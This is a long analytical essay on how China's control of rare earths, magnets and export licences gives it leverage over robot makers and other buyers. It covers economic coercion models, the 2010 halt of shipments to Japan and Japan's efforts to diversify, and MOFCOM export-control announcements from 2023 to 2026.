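*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) formalizes these ideas in a model with one dominant state, a hegemon, that can coordinate its own firms and foreign firms close to them. The hegemon has no legal power over its targets, who comply only if refusing would leave them worse off. A target that accepts the demand keeps its supplies, and one that refuses loses them. The gap between those two outcomes, which the paper calls Micro-Power, is the most the hegemon can ask for. The hegemon does best with a joint threat, in which a target that defies it on one matter loses many goods at once. For robots, Beijing could threaten to cut off magnets, motors and battery cells together.

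The hegemon can gain far more than the target gives up. The economists' example is American pressure on European firms to stop buying telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Each firm weighed only its own costs. But the equipment is worth more when more networks use it, so every firm that complied also made Huawei less attractive to firms that Washington could not pressure.

In a second paper by the same three economists, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), target countries can prepare for coercion. Governments first choose taxes and subsidies, then the hegemon makes its demands, and finally firms produce. In the simplest version, the hegemon takes the whole gain from trade, so each country does best to ban the hegemon's product and subsidise a home-made one. The hegemon loses all its power, and every country ends up worse off than if coercion had been impossible.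 The economists present this as an extreme case, and in their fuller model countries go only part of the way toward replacing the hegemon's product.

They also work out how power depends on market share. If a target loses the hegemon's supplies, the price of its imports of that good rises by this factor:

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here ω is the hegemon's share of those imports, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between different countries' versions of a good. The economists use σ = 6 for goods in general. The last column below uses σ = 2, an assumed value for a part that is hard to replace.

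| Hegemon's share of imports | Price factor, easy switching (σ = 6) | Price factor, hard switching (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.8 | 20 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 4 |

Most of the damage to the hegemon's position comes from the first ten percentage points of share it loses. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a target can become much more secure by moving a little of its spending, provided it picks the right inputs. This is encouraging for countries trying to build magnet plants, since they would not need to match China's output.

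The formula assumes that the target is small and can buy as much as it likes from the remaining suppliers at unchanged prices. That is reasonable if China cuts off one medium-sized country, but not if it stops selling magnets to everyone. All its customers would then compete for what other countries make, which is about 12,000 tonnes a year if world output is 200,000 tonnes and China's share is 94%. A million humanoids would need only 3,500 of those tonnes, but carmakers would be bidding too, and many of the plants outside China rely on metal that China refines. In the economists' own estimates of national power for 2019, nearly all of China's power comes from manufacturing, but all goods and non-financial services are grouped in one category, so the estimates cannot isolate rare earths.

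The formula also assumes that buyers have time to rearrange their purchases. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) instead holds prices fixed to capture the short run. Neither method accounts for how many months' supply of a particular part a company has in its warehouse, which can decide whether a threat works.

### A robot maker and a carmaker

A small model can add the warehouse. Let c be what a shortage costs the buyer each month, R the months it needs to replace the supplier, and S the months its stocks will last:

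Buyer's loss = c × (R − S), or zero if S is at least R

The seller loses its profit during the cut-off and also loses some customers for good. Let p be its monthly profit from this buyer, f the share of the trade that never returns, and T the months for which that trade would otherwise have continued:

Seller's loss = p × R + p × f × T

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the model. Each buyer needs 12 months to replace the supplier and has two months of stocks. The supplier earns $20 on each kilogram of magnet and permanently loses half of a trade that would have lasted another five years.

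| | Robot maker | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Output per month | 100 robots | 20,000 electric cars |
| Magnets per month | 350 kg | 40,000 kg |
| Earnings lost per machine not built | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of shortage per month | $1 million | $100 million |
| Buyer's total loss | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Seller's total loss | $0.3 million | $34 million |

In both cases the buyer loses roughly thirty times as much as the seller, because a magnet is a small part of a valuable machine. So the seller can bear the loss from carrying out its threat, and the buyer should accept any demand that costs it less than the shortage. Governments may not reason this way, because a state that gives in easily invites further demands. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models a similar bargain between states, with shortages on one side and lost export markets on the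 other. In that model, the defender has a political advantage that depends on the strength of the norm against yielding to coercion.

A billion-dollar loss at a carmaker, with its workers and suppliers, can push a government to make concessions. A $10 million loss at a robot company probably cannot, but it can push the company to make them. If the seller demands that the company stop supplying its own country's army, and military orders bring in less than $10 million, the company should agree, even if the defence ministry would have valued those robots at many times that. For now, Beijing probably has more leverage over which customers robot makers supply than over their governments' foreign policy.

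Stocks and replacement time strongly affect the result. This table gives the robot maker's loss. The carmaker's loss is a hundred times as large in every cell.

| Months to replace supplier | No stocks | 2 months of stocks | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $6m | $4m | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | $12m | $10m | $6m | 0 |
| 24 | $24m | $22m | $18m | $12m |

If magnets cost $80 a kilogram, another ten months' supply would cost the robot maker $280,000 and the carmaker $32 million. That looks like cheap insurance against losses of $10 million and $1 billion, but firms hesitate because most of the shortages they fear never happen, and a magnet cut for one motor may not fit the next design. A seller that licenses its exports can also refuse any order larger than the buyer's current needs.

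The supply in the bottom row is the hardest to replace. A maker of light robots can perhaps find ordinary magnets elsewhere within months. A maker that needs dysprosium may have to wait until someone builds and tunes a new separation plant, in which case a year of stocks covers only half the gap. Replacement also takes longer when the seller cuts off many buyers at once, because they all join the same queue.

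The model overstates the shortage because new supply usually arrives gradually. If supply grew evenly from zero to the full amount over 12 months, the buyer would be short six months' worth of magnets in total, so six months of stocks would be enough.

### A cut in magnets and a cut in oil

A country that loses its magnet imports can keep using the robots it has but cannot expand its fleet, because robots do not consume magnets as they run. Losing oil imports, the usual comparison, also stops existing machines. Engines burn oil, so the country has to park its lorries once stocks run out, which is why the IEA requires members to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports.

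A country with 100,000 robots that expects to double that number within a year would have about 100,000 instead of 200,000 after a complete year-long cut-off. Breakdowns would reduce the figure somewhat, because technicians would have to strip some robots for spares. Suppose a tenth of the robots each had one failed motor. If each robot had 30 identical motors, one stripped robot could repair 29 others, and stripping about 330 would be enough to repair the rest of the 10,000. More would have to be stripped in practice, since a knee motor does not fit a wrist. On the other hand, the magnets rarely wear out, and a workshop can often fit new windings or gears around an old rotor.

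Threatening to cut off magnets, actuators or batteries is a poor way to win concessions quickly. Petrol shortages bring voters onto the street within weeks, but few people protest when new robots aren't delivered. The threat is better suited to slowing a rival over years, particularly while the rival's robot fleet is young and growing fast. A cutoff hurts robot makers much sooner than it hurts the country, because they have to pay wages while they have nothing to sell.

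Wartime drones are the main exception. An attack drone flies once, and other small drones may last only days or weeks at the front, so an army uses them up more like fuel. A cut-off of motors would affect the army as soon as its stockpile ran out.

### A simulation built on expert answers

*Expert Insight-Based Modeling of Non-Kinetic Strategic Deterrence of Rare Earth Supply Disruption* (Meng, 2025) simulates how a rare earth cut-off would affect the American armed forces. It links four rare earths to weapons, the weapons to technology generations, and those to military capabilities, then uses two neural networks to model how each capability declines. In the simulation, the F-35 fighter loses more than 62% of its electronic warfare and long-range strike capability within about eleven months. Anti-submarine warfare holds up for 1.8 years, and intelligence and surveillance stays above 90%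 for 5.5 years before falling below 40%.

The key inputs came from Meng's answers in an interview with the chief executive of Rare Earth Exchanges, combined with data from government agencies and think tanks. No fighter fleet has been observed going years without new magnets, so the networks had no such decline to learn from, and the shape of the curves must come largely from the assumptions. The results are also inconsistent. Besides the eleven months for the F-35, Meng gives 2.5 years before air superiority starts to fail, and puts the turning point for fifth-generation fighters, which include the F-35, in the sixth year. A 62% fall within a year would also require most of the aircraft to need new magnets in that time, although a magnet normally outlasts the machine it is in.

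Expert judgement can still be useful where no data exist. Experts have to state which parts they think matter and how long a replacement would take, and a modeller can then vary each answer to see which ones change the result. This works best with several experts who answer separately, give ranges, and have been right about past shortages. Passing one person's answers through a neural network adds no evidence. The dollar figures for the robot maker and the carmaker call for similar caution because they are invented. Only the relations between them carry over to real companies, such as the loss reaching zero once stocks last as long as the search for a new supplier.

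### Why leverage wears out

After a cut-off, buyers prepare for the next one. Suppose the robot maker, after its $10 million loss, raises its stocks from two months to six and finds a second supplier that shortens the replacement time from 12 months to eight. A second cut-off would cost it $2 million, so the seller would have lost four fifths of its leverage by using it once. The best-known case of a buyer that prepared is Japan after the 2010 cut-off. Other buyers also learn from the victim's experience, so a cut-off aimed at one country weakens the seller's leverage in the rest of the world.

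Trade data suggest that a supplier's leverage wears out slowly in magnets. *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (Klimek, Baum and colleagues, 2025) followed 168 rare-earth-related product groups from 2007 to 2023. Countries that relied heavily on imports in 2008–2011 tended to become stronger exporters by 2020–2023, as one would expect if they had learned to make the goods themselves. But countries were less likely to develop an export strength where the supply of inputs such as magnets was risky. Import concentration also stayed roughly constant throughout. The result does not isolate the effect of Chinese pressure, because the study rates suppliers by a World Bank score for political stability, and a stable government can still stop exports.

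Leverage can also fade before the seller uses it, which gives the seller a reason to cut off supply early. Suppose a robot maker has six months of stocks and loses $1 million for each month it goes without supplies after that. New plants abroad will cut the time it needs to replace the seller from 24 months now to 18, 12 and then 6 over the next three years. A cut-off would cost it $18 million today, then $12 million, $6 million and finally nothing. Holding back helps the seller only if it persuades the buyers to stop building. Once governments have committed the money, they will probably finish the plants whatever the seller does, so waiting only weakens the threat. The risk of a cut-off may therefore be highest after countries have announced new plants but before those plants produce much.

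The seller can also try to drive the new plants out of business with low prices. Clayton and colleagues show that a hegemon may do better to subsidise its exports than to tax them, because low prices discourage rivals abroad from starting up and so preserve dependence it can exploit later. In textbook trade theory, a country with market power should tax its exports.

Licensing is another way to make leverage last. A total embargo cuts off all buyers at once and gives any new factory outside China a full order book, whereas a licensing office that approves most requests leaves most buyers content. The few it refuses can rarely finance an alternative by themselves. A company making 100 humanoids a month, for example, would use less than half a percent of the output of a 1,000-tonne magnet plant. The office can also tighten or relax supply without announcing a change of policy, and applicants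 have a reason not to complain publicly while their requests are pending.

The formal theory supports only part of this argument. In their model of fragmentation, Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon gains by committing itself to take only a small share of what its partners earn from the trade, because the partners then keep buying. They interpret international organisations partly as a way to make such commitments. A licensing office with wide discretion makes no such commitment, and a buyer that waits three months for an unexplained decision may start looking for another supplier, just as it would after a refusal. Licensing is therefore likely to preserve leverage longest when approvals are quick and predictable, but such approvals also make it a weaker threat from day to day.

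## The 2010 supply cut to Japan and what followed

In September 2010, Japanese importers reported that Chinese customs officers had stopped rare earth shipments to Japan. It is the only rare earth cut-off old enough for its long-run effects to be visible. Researchers treat it as a natural experiment, an unplanned event that affects some buyers and not others, but its effects are hard to isolate because it overlapped with a second shock. The reported halt affected Japan for about two months, while export quotas that China had tightened that July restricted supply to every buyer outside China until 2015. The quotas caused most of the price rises that people usually blame on the halt.

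### The collision and the halt

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain and on 19 September extended his detention. China cancelled ministerial exchanges, detained four Japanese nationals and barred Japanese companies from bidding for public projects. *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, an essay by Wang, Cook and Teixeira of the Breakthrough Institute, dates the start of the halt in rare earth exports to Japan to 21 September. Japan released the captain within four days. Chinese customs offices began clearing some shipments a few days later, but delays lasted until the middle of November.

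Probably no Japanese factory ran out of rare earths in four days, so if the halt influenced the captain's release, it did so through fear of what might follow. Nobody can separate the halt's effect from that of the four detentions and the other measures. The captain returned to China, but Japan conceded nothing on the islands. Vekasi (2018), in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*, calls the political effect very narrow at best and notes that Japan effectively nationalised the islands in 2012.

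### Was there an embargo?

China never announced a halt, and Premier Wen Jiabao denied one. Commerce minister Chen Deming suggested on television that Chinese traders might have stopped selling to Japan out of patriotism.

Several scholars doubt that there was an embargo. King and Armstrong questioned it in *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (2013). The political scientist Iain Johnston went through Japanese customs records port by port and found "no obvious pattern" of falling arrivals. In a 2023 report for Global Trade Alert, a project that monitors trade policy, Evenett and Fritz complain that later writers repeat a New York Times report of 22 September 2010 as fact. Sanderson's paper from this year still cites that article. Global Trade Alert's own database, however, lists the halt as a Chinese restriction in force from 21 September to 20 November. Ifri, a French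 institute of international relations, noted at the time that exporters had nearly used up the year's quota of just over 30,000 tonnes, which could have reduced shipments without any order from Beijing.

The best evidence for a halt is a survey of 152 firms that Japan's economy ministry ran in the weeks that followed. Of the 66 that replied, 31 traded in rare earths, and Vekasi reports that all 31 had run into trouble. About a quarter faced new licensing procedures they could not complete, 35% had exports refused at Chinese customs, and 45% had goods stopped in the bonded area. Firms with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, but that alone does not easily explain why all 31 reported trouble. Chen's account of patriotic traders also fits poorly, since 10 of the 32 companies licensed to export were foreign.

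The timing does not fit the quota explanation well. Wang and colleagues found that traders said in late September that exporters would not use up their quotas until late October at the earliest, and that producers with quota left had held back. Buyers outside Japan also recovered sooner. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school journal, reports that shipments to the United States and Europe resumed within ten days, although Wang and colleagues found complaints from some of those buyers into November.

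The customs records are a weak test of the supply cut. Japan imported about 28,500 tonnes of rare earths in 2010, 82% of it from China, which is about 450 tonnes a week from China. Gholz and Hughes, in *Market structure and economic sanctions* (2021), point out that one small ship carrying some smuggled material could have covered much of the shortfall. Monthly totals also mix cheap cerium with costly dysprosium, and rising prices can keep the value of imports steady while the tonnage falls. Japanese officials and a business reporter told Gholz and Hughes that they believed Beijing had issued a central order, and the reporter thought that customs houses had applied it unevenly.

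China most likely halted rare-earth shipments to Japan without declaring it, and some still got through. Japan would have reacted much the same whether or not this is right, because its firms and officials believed they faced a sanction. The shipments that got through matter a good deal for measuring China's leverage, because a halt that barely shows in the customs data is poor evidence of what a complete one would do.

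### Prices, quotas and the WTO case

According to figures Sanderson cites, the price of dysprosium oxide rose 26-fold, from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011. Prices began rising 20 months before the collision and peaked nine months after the halt ended, although the increase is often presented as the effect of the halt.

The quotas fit the dates better. China had set export quotas since 1999 and reduced them each year from 2005. In July 2010 it cut the quota for the second half of the year by 72%. It raised some export tariffs in January 2011 and extended the quotas to ferroalloys (mixtures of rare earths and iron) in May. Prices peaked in the second half of 2011. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) puts the rise at tenfold for terbium and europium and 45-fold for cerium, compared with about fourfold for oil in 1974.

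Cerium's price rose the most even though it is the most abundant rare earth, probably because China set its export quotas in tonnes. An exporter with a limited tonnage earns more by shipping dysprosium than cerium, so the cheaper elements became scarce abroad although China had plenty. An embargo aimed at Japan's magnet industry would not have had this effect on cerium, which is mostly used in catalysts and glass polishing.

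In March 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan brought a case at the World Trade Organization, Japan's first there against China. China defended its export quotas as a way to conserve an exhaustible resource. The judges found that the quotas served industrial policy, and the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, upheld the ruling on 7 August 2014. China replaced the quotas with export licences in 2015.

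The plaintiffs won more than four years after the July 2010 cut, but prices had already fallen a long way by then. The case is also a weak precedent for magnets today, because China now justifies its controls by national security, a defence it did not use in 2012, and WTO rules give states much more room on security than on conservation.

### How buyers got round the shortage

Gholz and Hughes chose the 2010 episode because conditions should have been close to ideal for a sanction. China supplied nearly all the world's rare earths, and Japan was the biggest foreign buyer. They traced events step by step, mainly through 2014 interviews with Japanese officials, traders and manufacturers, and concluded that Japan escaped most of the harm.

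Their theory has three variables. The first is how much of the supply the sender controls. The second is the target's share of world demand, because a target that buys only a small share can outbid other customers for what remains, as importers did after the 1973 oil embargo. The third is how easily the target's firms can manage with less. Gholz had made a similar argument in a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, which described exporters smuggling material out of China or shipping lightly processed alloys that the quotas did not cover. China brought ferroalloys under quota in May 2011, which suggests that exporters had been using the second method.

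Manufacturers also cut their use of rare earths. According to *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (Seaman 2012), magnet makers such as Hitachi Metals reduced the dysprosium in their products, glass makers replaced cerium polishing powder with zirconium compounds, and some magnet plants recovered up to 30% of their raw material from their own waste. Japan's customs records give a rough measure of the result. The table annualises Seaman's figures for the first half of 2012.

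| Japan's rare earth imports | 2010 | 2012 (first half, annualised) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 28,500 t | 12,200 t |
| From China | 23,400 t (82%) | 6,000 t (49%) |
| From elsewhere | 5,100 t | 6,200 t |

Imports from China fell by about three quarters, while imports from everywhere else grew by only a fifth. China's share therefore fell almost entirely because Japan bought less, rather than because it diversified. (Seaman gives the fall in total imports as 67%, but these tonnages make it 57%.) Japan bought less partly because of clever engineering, partly because of the weak economy and the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, and perhaps partly because firms were using up stocks they had built in the panic.

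Vietnam and Laos supplied nearly 15% of Japan's rare earth imports in early 2012. Since Laos had no working rare earth mine and Vietnam did not expect significant output before 2013, much of that material was probably Chinese. Routing Chinese material through other countries protects the buyer, because China would have to police several countries to stop it, but China is still the producer.

Stocks helped less than one might expect. Gholz and Hughes cite Santoku, a Japanese processor that held a year's supply of magnet grinding waste for recycling. When the crisis came, its customers asked it to build the stock up to two years' supply instead of drawing it down. A firm that does not know how long a shortage will last protects its stock, so stockpiles can add to demand during a shortage instead of relieving it. The simple model of a robot maker's loss is therefore too optimistic in assuming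 that each month of stock covers a month of shortage.

### Two mines and the magnet makers

Gholz and Hughes's argument is persuasive only up to 2012, because the adjustment they describe depended on high prices. When prices fell, most of the new supply disappeared.

The main American response to the crisis was to reopen the Mountain Pass mine, which the American company Molycorp bought and restarted to profit from the shortage. Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015, the year China dropped its quotas. The mine restarted in 2018 under MP Materials, with a Chinese company, Shenghe, as a minority shareholder, and sent its ore to Chinese processing plants until 2025.

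The Australian miner Lynas faced the same fall in prices and survived. Its separation plant in Malaysia began making light rare earth oxides in 2013, but the Malaysian government had approved it six years earlier, so even this new supply was planned before the crisis. Lynas was struggling by 2016, and according to press reports that Gholz and Hughes cite, its Japanese investors rescued it. Its most obvious advantage over Molycorp was a lender that cared more about supply than profit, but the companies also differed in their ore and costs, so the comparison proves little by itself.

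Alfaro and colleagues also argue that prices fell mainly because China relaxed its restrictions and users needed less rare earth, and to a lesser extent because foreign producers entered the market.

Meanwhile, magnet making moved towards China. While the quotas lasted, rare earths cost much more outside China than inside it, which gave magnet makers a reason to relocate there in addition to the tax rebate. Vekasi notes that Japanese firms whose products need rare earths had started moving there. Global Trade Alert explains that when a country with a large share of a material restricts exports, foreign manufacturers may find it cheaper to build there than to pay the world price.

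Indonesia tried this deliberately when it banned exports of nickel ore in 2014. Its stainless steel exports took two years to pick up, and its exports of other nickel products took five. Stainless steel exports from the rest of the world fell 24% in the first two years. Indonesia also offered long tax holidays, so the ban was not the only cause. It is similarly hard to separate the effect of China's quotas from the effects of its cheap inputs and existing industry. Japan's share of sintered magnets was already falling before 2010 and might have kept falling anyway.

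China's restrictions gained it little politically from Japan, and buyers coped with the shortage faster than most people expected. Yet fifteen years later, China has a larger share of the supply-chain stage that matters most for robots.

### What the shock did to innovation

Alfaro and colleagues asked whether the shortage pushed industries outside China to invent ways to use smaller amounts of rare earths. They estimated how much of five rare earths each manufacturing industry needs, directly and through its suppliers, by combining US Geological Survey data with a US table of what industries buy from one another. They weighted each element by how hard it is to replace, using a 0-to-100 scale that experts based on 2008 technology, on which dysprosium scores near the top. They used the weighted sum to measure each industry's sensitivity to the shock.

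For innovation, they collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths and used a language model, GPT-4, to match each one to an industry and to pick out those that save rare earths or replace them. The classification is generous in places. One patent that the model counted covers golf balls made with a neodymium catalyst. The method then compares sensitive industries with less sensitive ones, before and after 2010:

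patents = β × (sensitivity × after 2010) + controls + usual level for that industry and region + shocks to that region in that year

The coefficient β measures how much more patenting grew in the sensitive industries. The controls include all other patenting in the same industry, so a general boom in electric cars, for example, should not count as a response to rare earth prices.

Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more sensitive than average produced 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, which would add up to about 3% over eight years. The export effect was largest in Japan and indistinguishable from zero in the United States. Chinese industries, which had no shortage, showed no clear effect on either measure.

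The economists conclude that the restriction backfired on China, and they support this with a model of world trade. In the model, China gains a lot and everyone else loses if technology stays fixed, but the losses elsewhere nearly disappear if industries can innovate. However, they set the strength of the innovation response to match the patent data, so the results show what the patent data imply and are not a separate test of the finding.

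There is good evidence that the supply restrictions prompted the surge in patents, partly because the surge faded after 2015, when the quotas ended. A long trend towards green technology would have continued. But the fading also makes the result less reassuring for buyers, because inventors responded to high prices and went back to other work once prices fell. The knowledge of how to use less dysprosium lasted, but any magnet maker can apply it, including the Chinese companies that now make most of the magnets.

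### Japan's fifteen years

Japan tried harder than any other country to reduce its dependence, and it kept trying after prices fell. Vekasi compares Japan with the United States using an index of import diversity, on which 0 means a single supplier and values closer to 1 mean more diverse imports. Both countries stood near 0.2 before 2010. By 2013–14 Japan had reached about 0.6 and the United States about 0.4. Quotas and prices cannot fully explain Japan's shift in Vekasi's statistical model, and Vekasi concludes that political coercion triggered it. That is plausible, although Japan also had a large magnet industry to protect and the United States had hardly any. The index counts Vietnam and Laos as independent suppliers.

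Most of the money came through JOGMEC, a state-owned company that finances overseas mining and energy projects. Sanderson lists its rare earth investments:

| Year | Project | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Lynas, Australia and Malaysia | $250 million | Light rare earths |
| 2020 | Lofdal, Namibia | $12 million | Heavy rare earths |
| 2022 | Lynas, Australia | $9 million | Exploration |
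| 2023 | Lynas, Australia and Malaysia | $134 million | Heavy rare earths |
| 2025 | Caremag, France | Up to €110 million | Refinery |
| 2025 | REAlloys, US and Canada | None committed yet | Preliminary agreement |

The total is roughly $525 million, nearly half of it in 2011, and the list has no entries from 2012 to 2019. That is a small sum for a national policy, less than many individual car factories cost.

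In March 2026 Lynas, JOGMEC and the trading house Sojitz agreed on a new contract for 5,000 tonnes a year of neodymium and praseodymium, with a floor price of $110 a kilogram. Neodymium oxide sold for $73 in 2025. If prices returned to that level, the buyers would pay about $185 million a year above the market price, which would add about $40 to the cost of a humanoid with 3.5 kilograms of magnets. The floor protects Lynas against the kind of price fall that bankrupted Molycorp. It costs the buyers nothing while prices stay above it, as they did in early 2026.

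The contract covers about 15,000 tonnes of magnets before losses, which is more than Japan now makes and enough for some four million humanoid robots.

China's share of Japan's rare earth imports is much less encouraging. It fell from 82% in 2010 to 49% in early 2012. *Lessons from Japan's efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths* includes an estimate from Japan's Institute of Energy Economics that it had climbed back to around 70% by late 2025. Sanderson cites a Bloomberg figure of 76% for January 2026. One month's data can mislead, and the three sources may not count the same products. Taken at face value, the figures show that fifteen years of effort reduced the share by six percentage points. Demand grew faster than Lynas could supply, and *Lessons from Japan's efforts* suggests that makers of ordinary consumer goods are unlikely to pay extra for material from outside China.

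These shares probably understate Japan's progress on light rare earths for magnets and overstate it on heavy ones. Tonnage figures count cerium for polishing glass as much as the metals in a magnet, though buying cerium from China carries little risk. Japan now has a dependable source of light rare earths for magnets but no comparable source of dysprosium and terbium. Lynas's Australian ore contains little of them, and the company began separating heavy rare earths in Malaysia only in 2025. Under the new contract, up to 75% of that output will go to Japan. So when Beijing banned exports of dual-use items (goods with civilian and military uses) to Japanese military users in January 2026, Japan still relied on China for the heavy elements that it had first set out to replace in 2010.

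### From barrels of oxide to robot joints

In 2010 Japan was mostly buying oxides and metals for its own magnet factories. Neodymium oxide varies little from one firm to another, and a trader in Hanoi could repack it. A robot maker, by contrast, buys magnets cut and coated for a particular motor, and it can't use Vietnamese oxide unless it has a magnet factory nearby.

The leaks would probably be smaller now as well. China had more than 2,000 rare earth mines around 2010, many of them illegal. Since 2024 only two state-backed groups have received production quotas, and the licensing office asks exporters who the final buyer is. But a few smuggled tonnes would meet a much larger share of demand from humanoid makers, because the magnets in all the humanoids built in 2025 weighed far less than the rare earths Japan imported from China each week in 2010.

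The 2010 halt also hurt factories in China, which needed Japanese components that contained rare earths. Seaman believes their complaints helped end the halt. Chinese robot makers depend on Japanese reducers and ball screws in much the same way, so a cut-off aimed at Japan's robot industry could hurt them too within months. American robot makers have fewer parts to withhold from China, apart from Nvidia's onboard computers.

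The episode is least informative about a long cut-off. Shipments resumed after about two months, when some Japanese firms still had stocks they had refused to use. Nobody observed what a magnet user does once its stocks are gone. The demand was also unusually easy to meet, because Japan only had to release one man. A government asked to change its defence policy or its chip exports would have far more reason to hold out.

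## China's licensing rules since 2023 and what customs data show

In 2010 Beijing denied that it had stopped rare earth shipments to Japan. Since 2023 it has published its restrictions in numbered announcements from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) that list which goods need an export licence. The legal basis is the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, and regulations on dual-use items that took effect in December 2024. Sanderson concludes that Beijing built this system before Donald Trump raised tariffs in 2025, and that the tariffs gave Beijing an opportunity to use it.

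### The rules in order

China has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023 and for high-grade graphite since December 2023. Some motor drives use gallium in their fast-switching transistors, and graphite is the usual negative electrode material in lithium-ion cells. Exporters with a licence could still sell all three to any country.

In December 2023 Beijing also banned the export of technology for making rare earth magnets, adding to an older ban on separation technology. The new ban affects anyone trying to build a magnet factory abroad, but not magnet buyers. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2025年第28号* (2025) revised the list of banned and restricted technologies in July 2025, adding methods for making battery cathodes.

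Announcement No. 46, of December 2024, restricted exports only to the United States. Its first clause bans all dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes. Under the second, China in principle refuses export licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and checks graphite exports more strictly. Superhard materials include the synthetic diamond in grinding wheels used to cut magnets and finish hardened screws. The text, reprinted by Guangxi News (2026), also makes people and companies in any country liable if they pass on Chinese goods to the United States in breach of it. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) reports that the second clause, suspended since November 2025, will stay suspended until 27 January 2027. The military ban has remained in force throughout.

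On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing issued the rule that matters most to robot makers, MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025). It requires a licence to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, as metals, oxides, compounds or certain alloys. It also covers samarium-cobalt magnets and any NdFeB magnet that contains terbium or dysprosium. The rule sets no minimum content, so a magnet with a thin diffused layer of dysprosium needs a licence. Neodymium, praseodymium and NdFeB magnets without heavy rare earths do not.

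The April list extends to magnets and magnetic powder but does not mention motors, actuators or robots. On its wording, a Chinese company can therefore export a finished robot joint without a licence, even if the magnets inside contain dysprosium. Foreign robot makers can legally avoid the rule this way, but only by buying their motors from China, which suits Beijing's wish to export finished goods.

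### The October 2025 package

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM issued six more announcements. No. 55 covered superhard materials. MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第56号* (2025) lists equipment that separation plants need, such as kilns and extraction tanks, and the only motors it lists drive the stirrers in processing tanks. MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第57号* (2025) extended licensing to holmium, erbium and three other rare earths. It also lists holmium magnets, which would close a loophole, because magnet makers can replace some dysprosium with holmium.

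MOFCOM's *商務部公告 2025年第62号* (2025) required licences to export know-how at every stage from mining to magnet making and recycling. It also covered assembling, adjusting, repairing or upgrading production lines. Exporters of uncontrolled goods would need permission too if they knew the goods would help a rare earth or magnet plant abroad. A Chinese technician flying to Vietnam to adjust a sintering furnace would probably have needed a licence.

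The most ambitious rule was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), an extraterritorial control that required a Chinese licence for trade between other countries. A factory in Vietnam selling magnets to Germany would have needed Beijing's permission if Chinese-origin heavy rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the magnets' value, if it had made them with Chinese technology, or if it was reselling magnets made in China. The English translation, from Georgetown University, suggests that goods made with Chinese technology must also contain Chinese rare earths. The original, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025第61号* (2025), has no such condition, so the rule would cover a magnet made from Australian ore on a Chinese-designed line.

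No. 61 also covered "parts, components, and modules" containing the controlled magnets, which is the closest any of the rare earth announcements comes to covering actuators. The 0.1% threshold is easy to exceed. According to China Post Securities, the average joint in Unitree's G1 costs about $170 in parts, and 0.1% of that is 17 cents, the price of 0.7 grams of dysprosium oxide in 2025. A joint with 50 grams of a moderately heat-resistant magnet would contain more than twice that amount of dysprosium oxide.

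A whole humanoid is closer to the rule's threshold, though the wording leaves it unclear whether one would count as a "module". The 35–79 grams of dysprosium that Alden estimates it contains are worth $10–22, or 0.04–0.09% of the $25,000 that the Huafu analysts estimate for Optimus's parts. If dysprosium tripled in price abroad, as it did in 2025, the same robot would exceed the threshold, so a shortage that China caused would have extended its rule to more products.

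Under No. 61, MOFCOM would in principle have refused exports for military use, exports to firms on its blacklists, and exports to subsidiaries at least half owned by those firms. It would have decided case by case on materials for advanced chips and for research on AI with potential military uses, a phrase that could describe the software of many robots. In *中国出口管制新规要点解析* (2025), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun describe the new rules as combining extraterritorial reach, a minimum-content threshold and control over the products of Chinese technology. American chip controls also use all three.

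The battery rules in MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第58号* (2025) would have affected robots less. They set the threshold for lithium-ion cells and packs at 300 watt-hours per kilogram, and the G1's pack stores about 170. Long-range drones, which need the lightest cells, come closer to the threshold. The announcement would have affected anyone building a battery factory abroad more, because it also covered machines for winding, stacking and filling cells, as well as cathode and graphite anode materials.

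Most of the October package never took effect. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the date that the Japanese trade agency's *中国におけるレアアース輸出管理の新たな動向* (2026) gives for the deal, though Sanderson puts the meeting on 7 November. MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), issued on 7 November, suspended all six announcements for a year. The battery rules were due to start the next day and the 0.1% rule on 1 December, but the part of No. 61 on reselling Chinese-made items had already been in force for four weeks. According to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), Beijing has now extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, while it negotiates with Washington. The suspension never covered No. 18.

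### Japan, and the position now

In January 2026 Beijing banned exports of dual-use items to Japanese military users, for military purposes, and for any other use that could strengthen Japan's military. Sanderson links the ban to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about defending Taiwan. In February MOFCOM barred 20 Japanese organisations from receiving dual-use items, including the space agency JAXA and several units of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. It put 20 more on a watch list, including the magnet maker TDK and Sumitomo Heavy Industries, whose products include robot gears. In June 2026 Beijing listed ten American firms.

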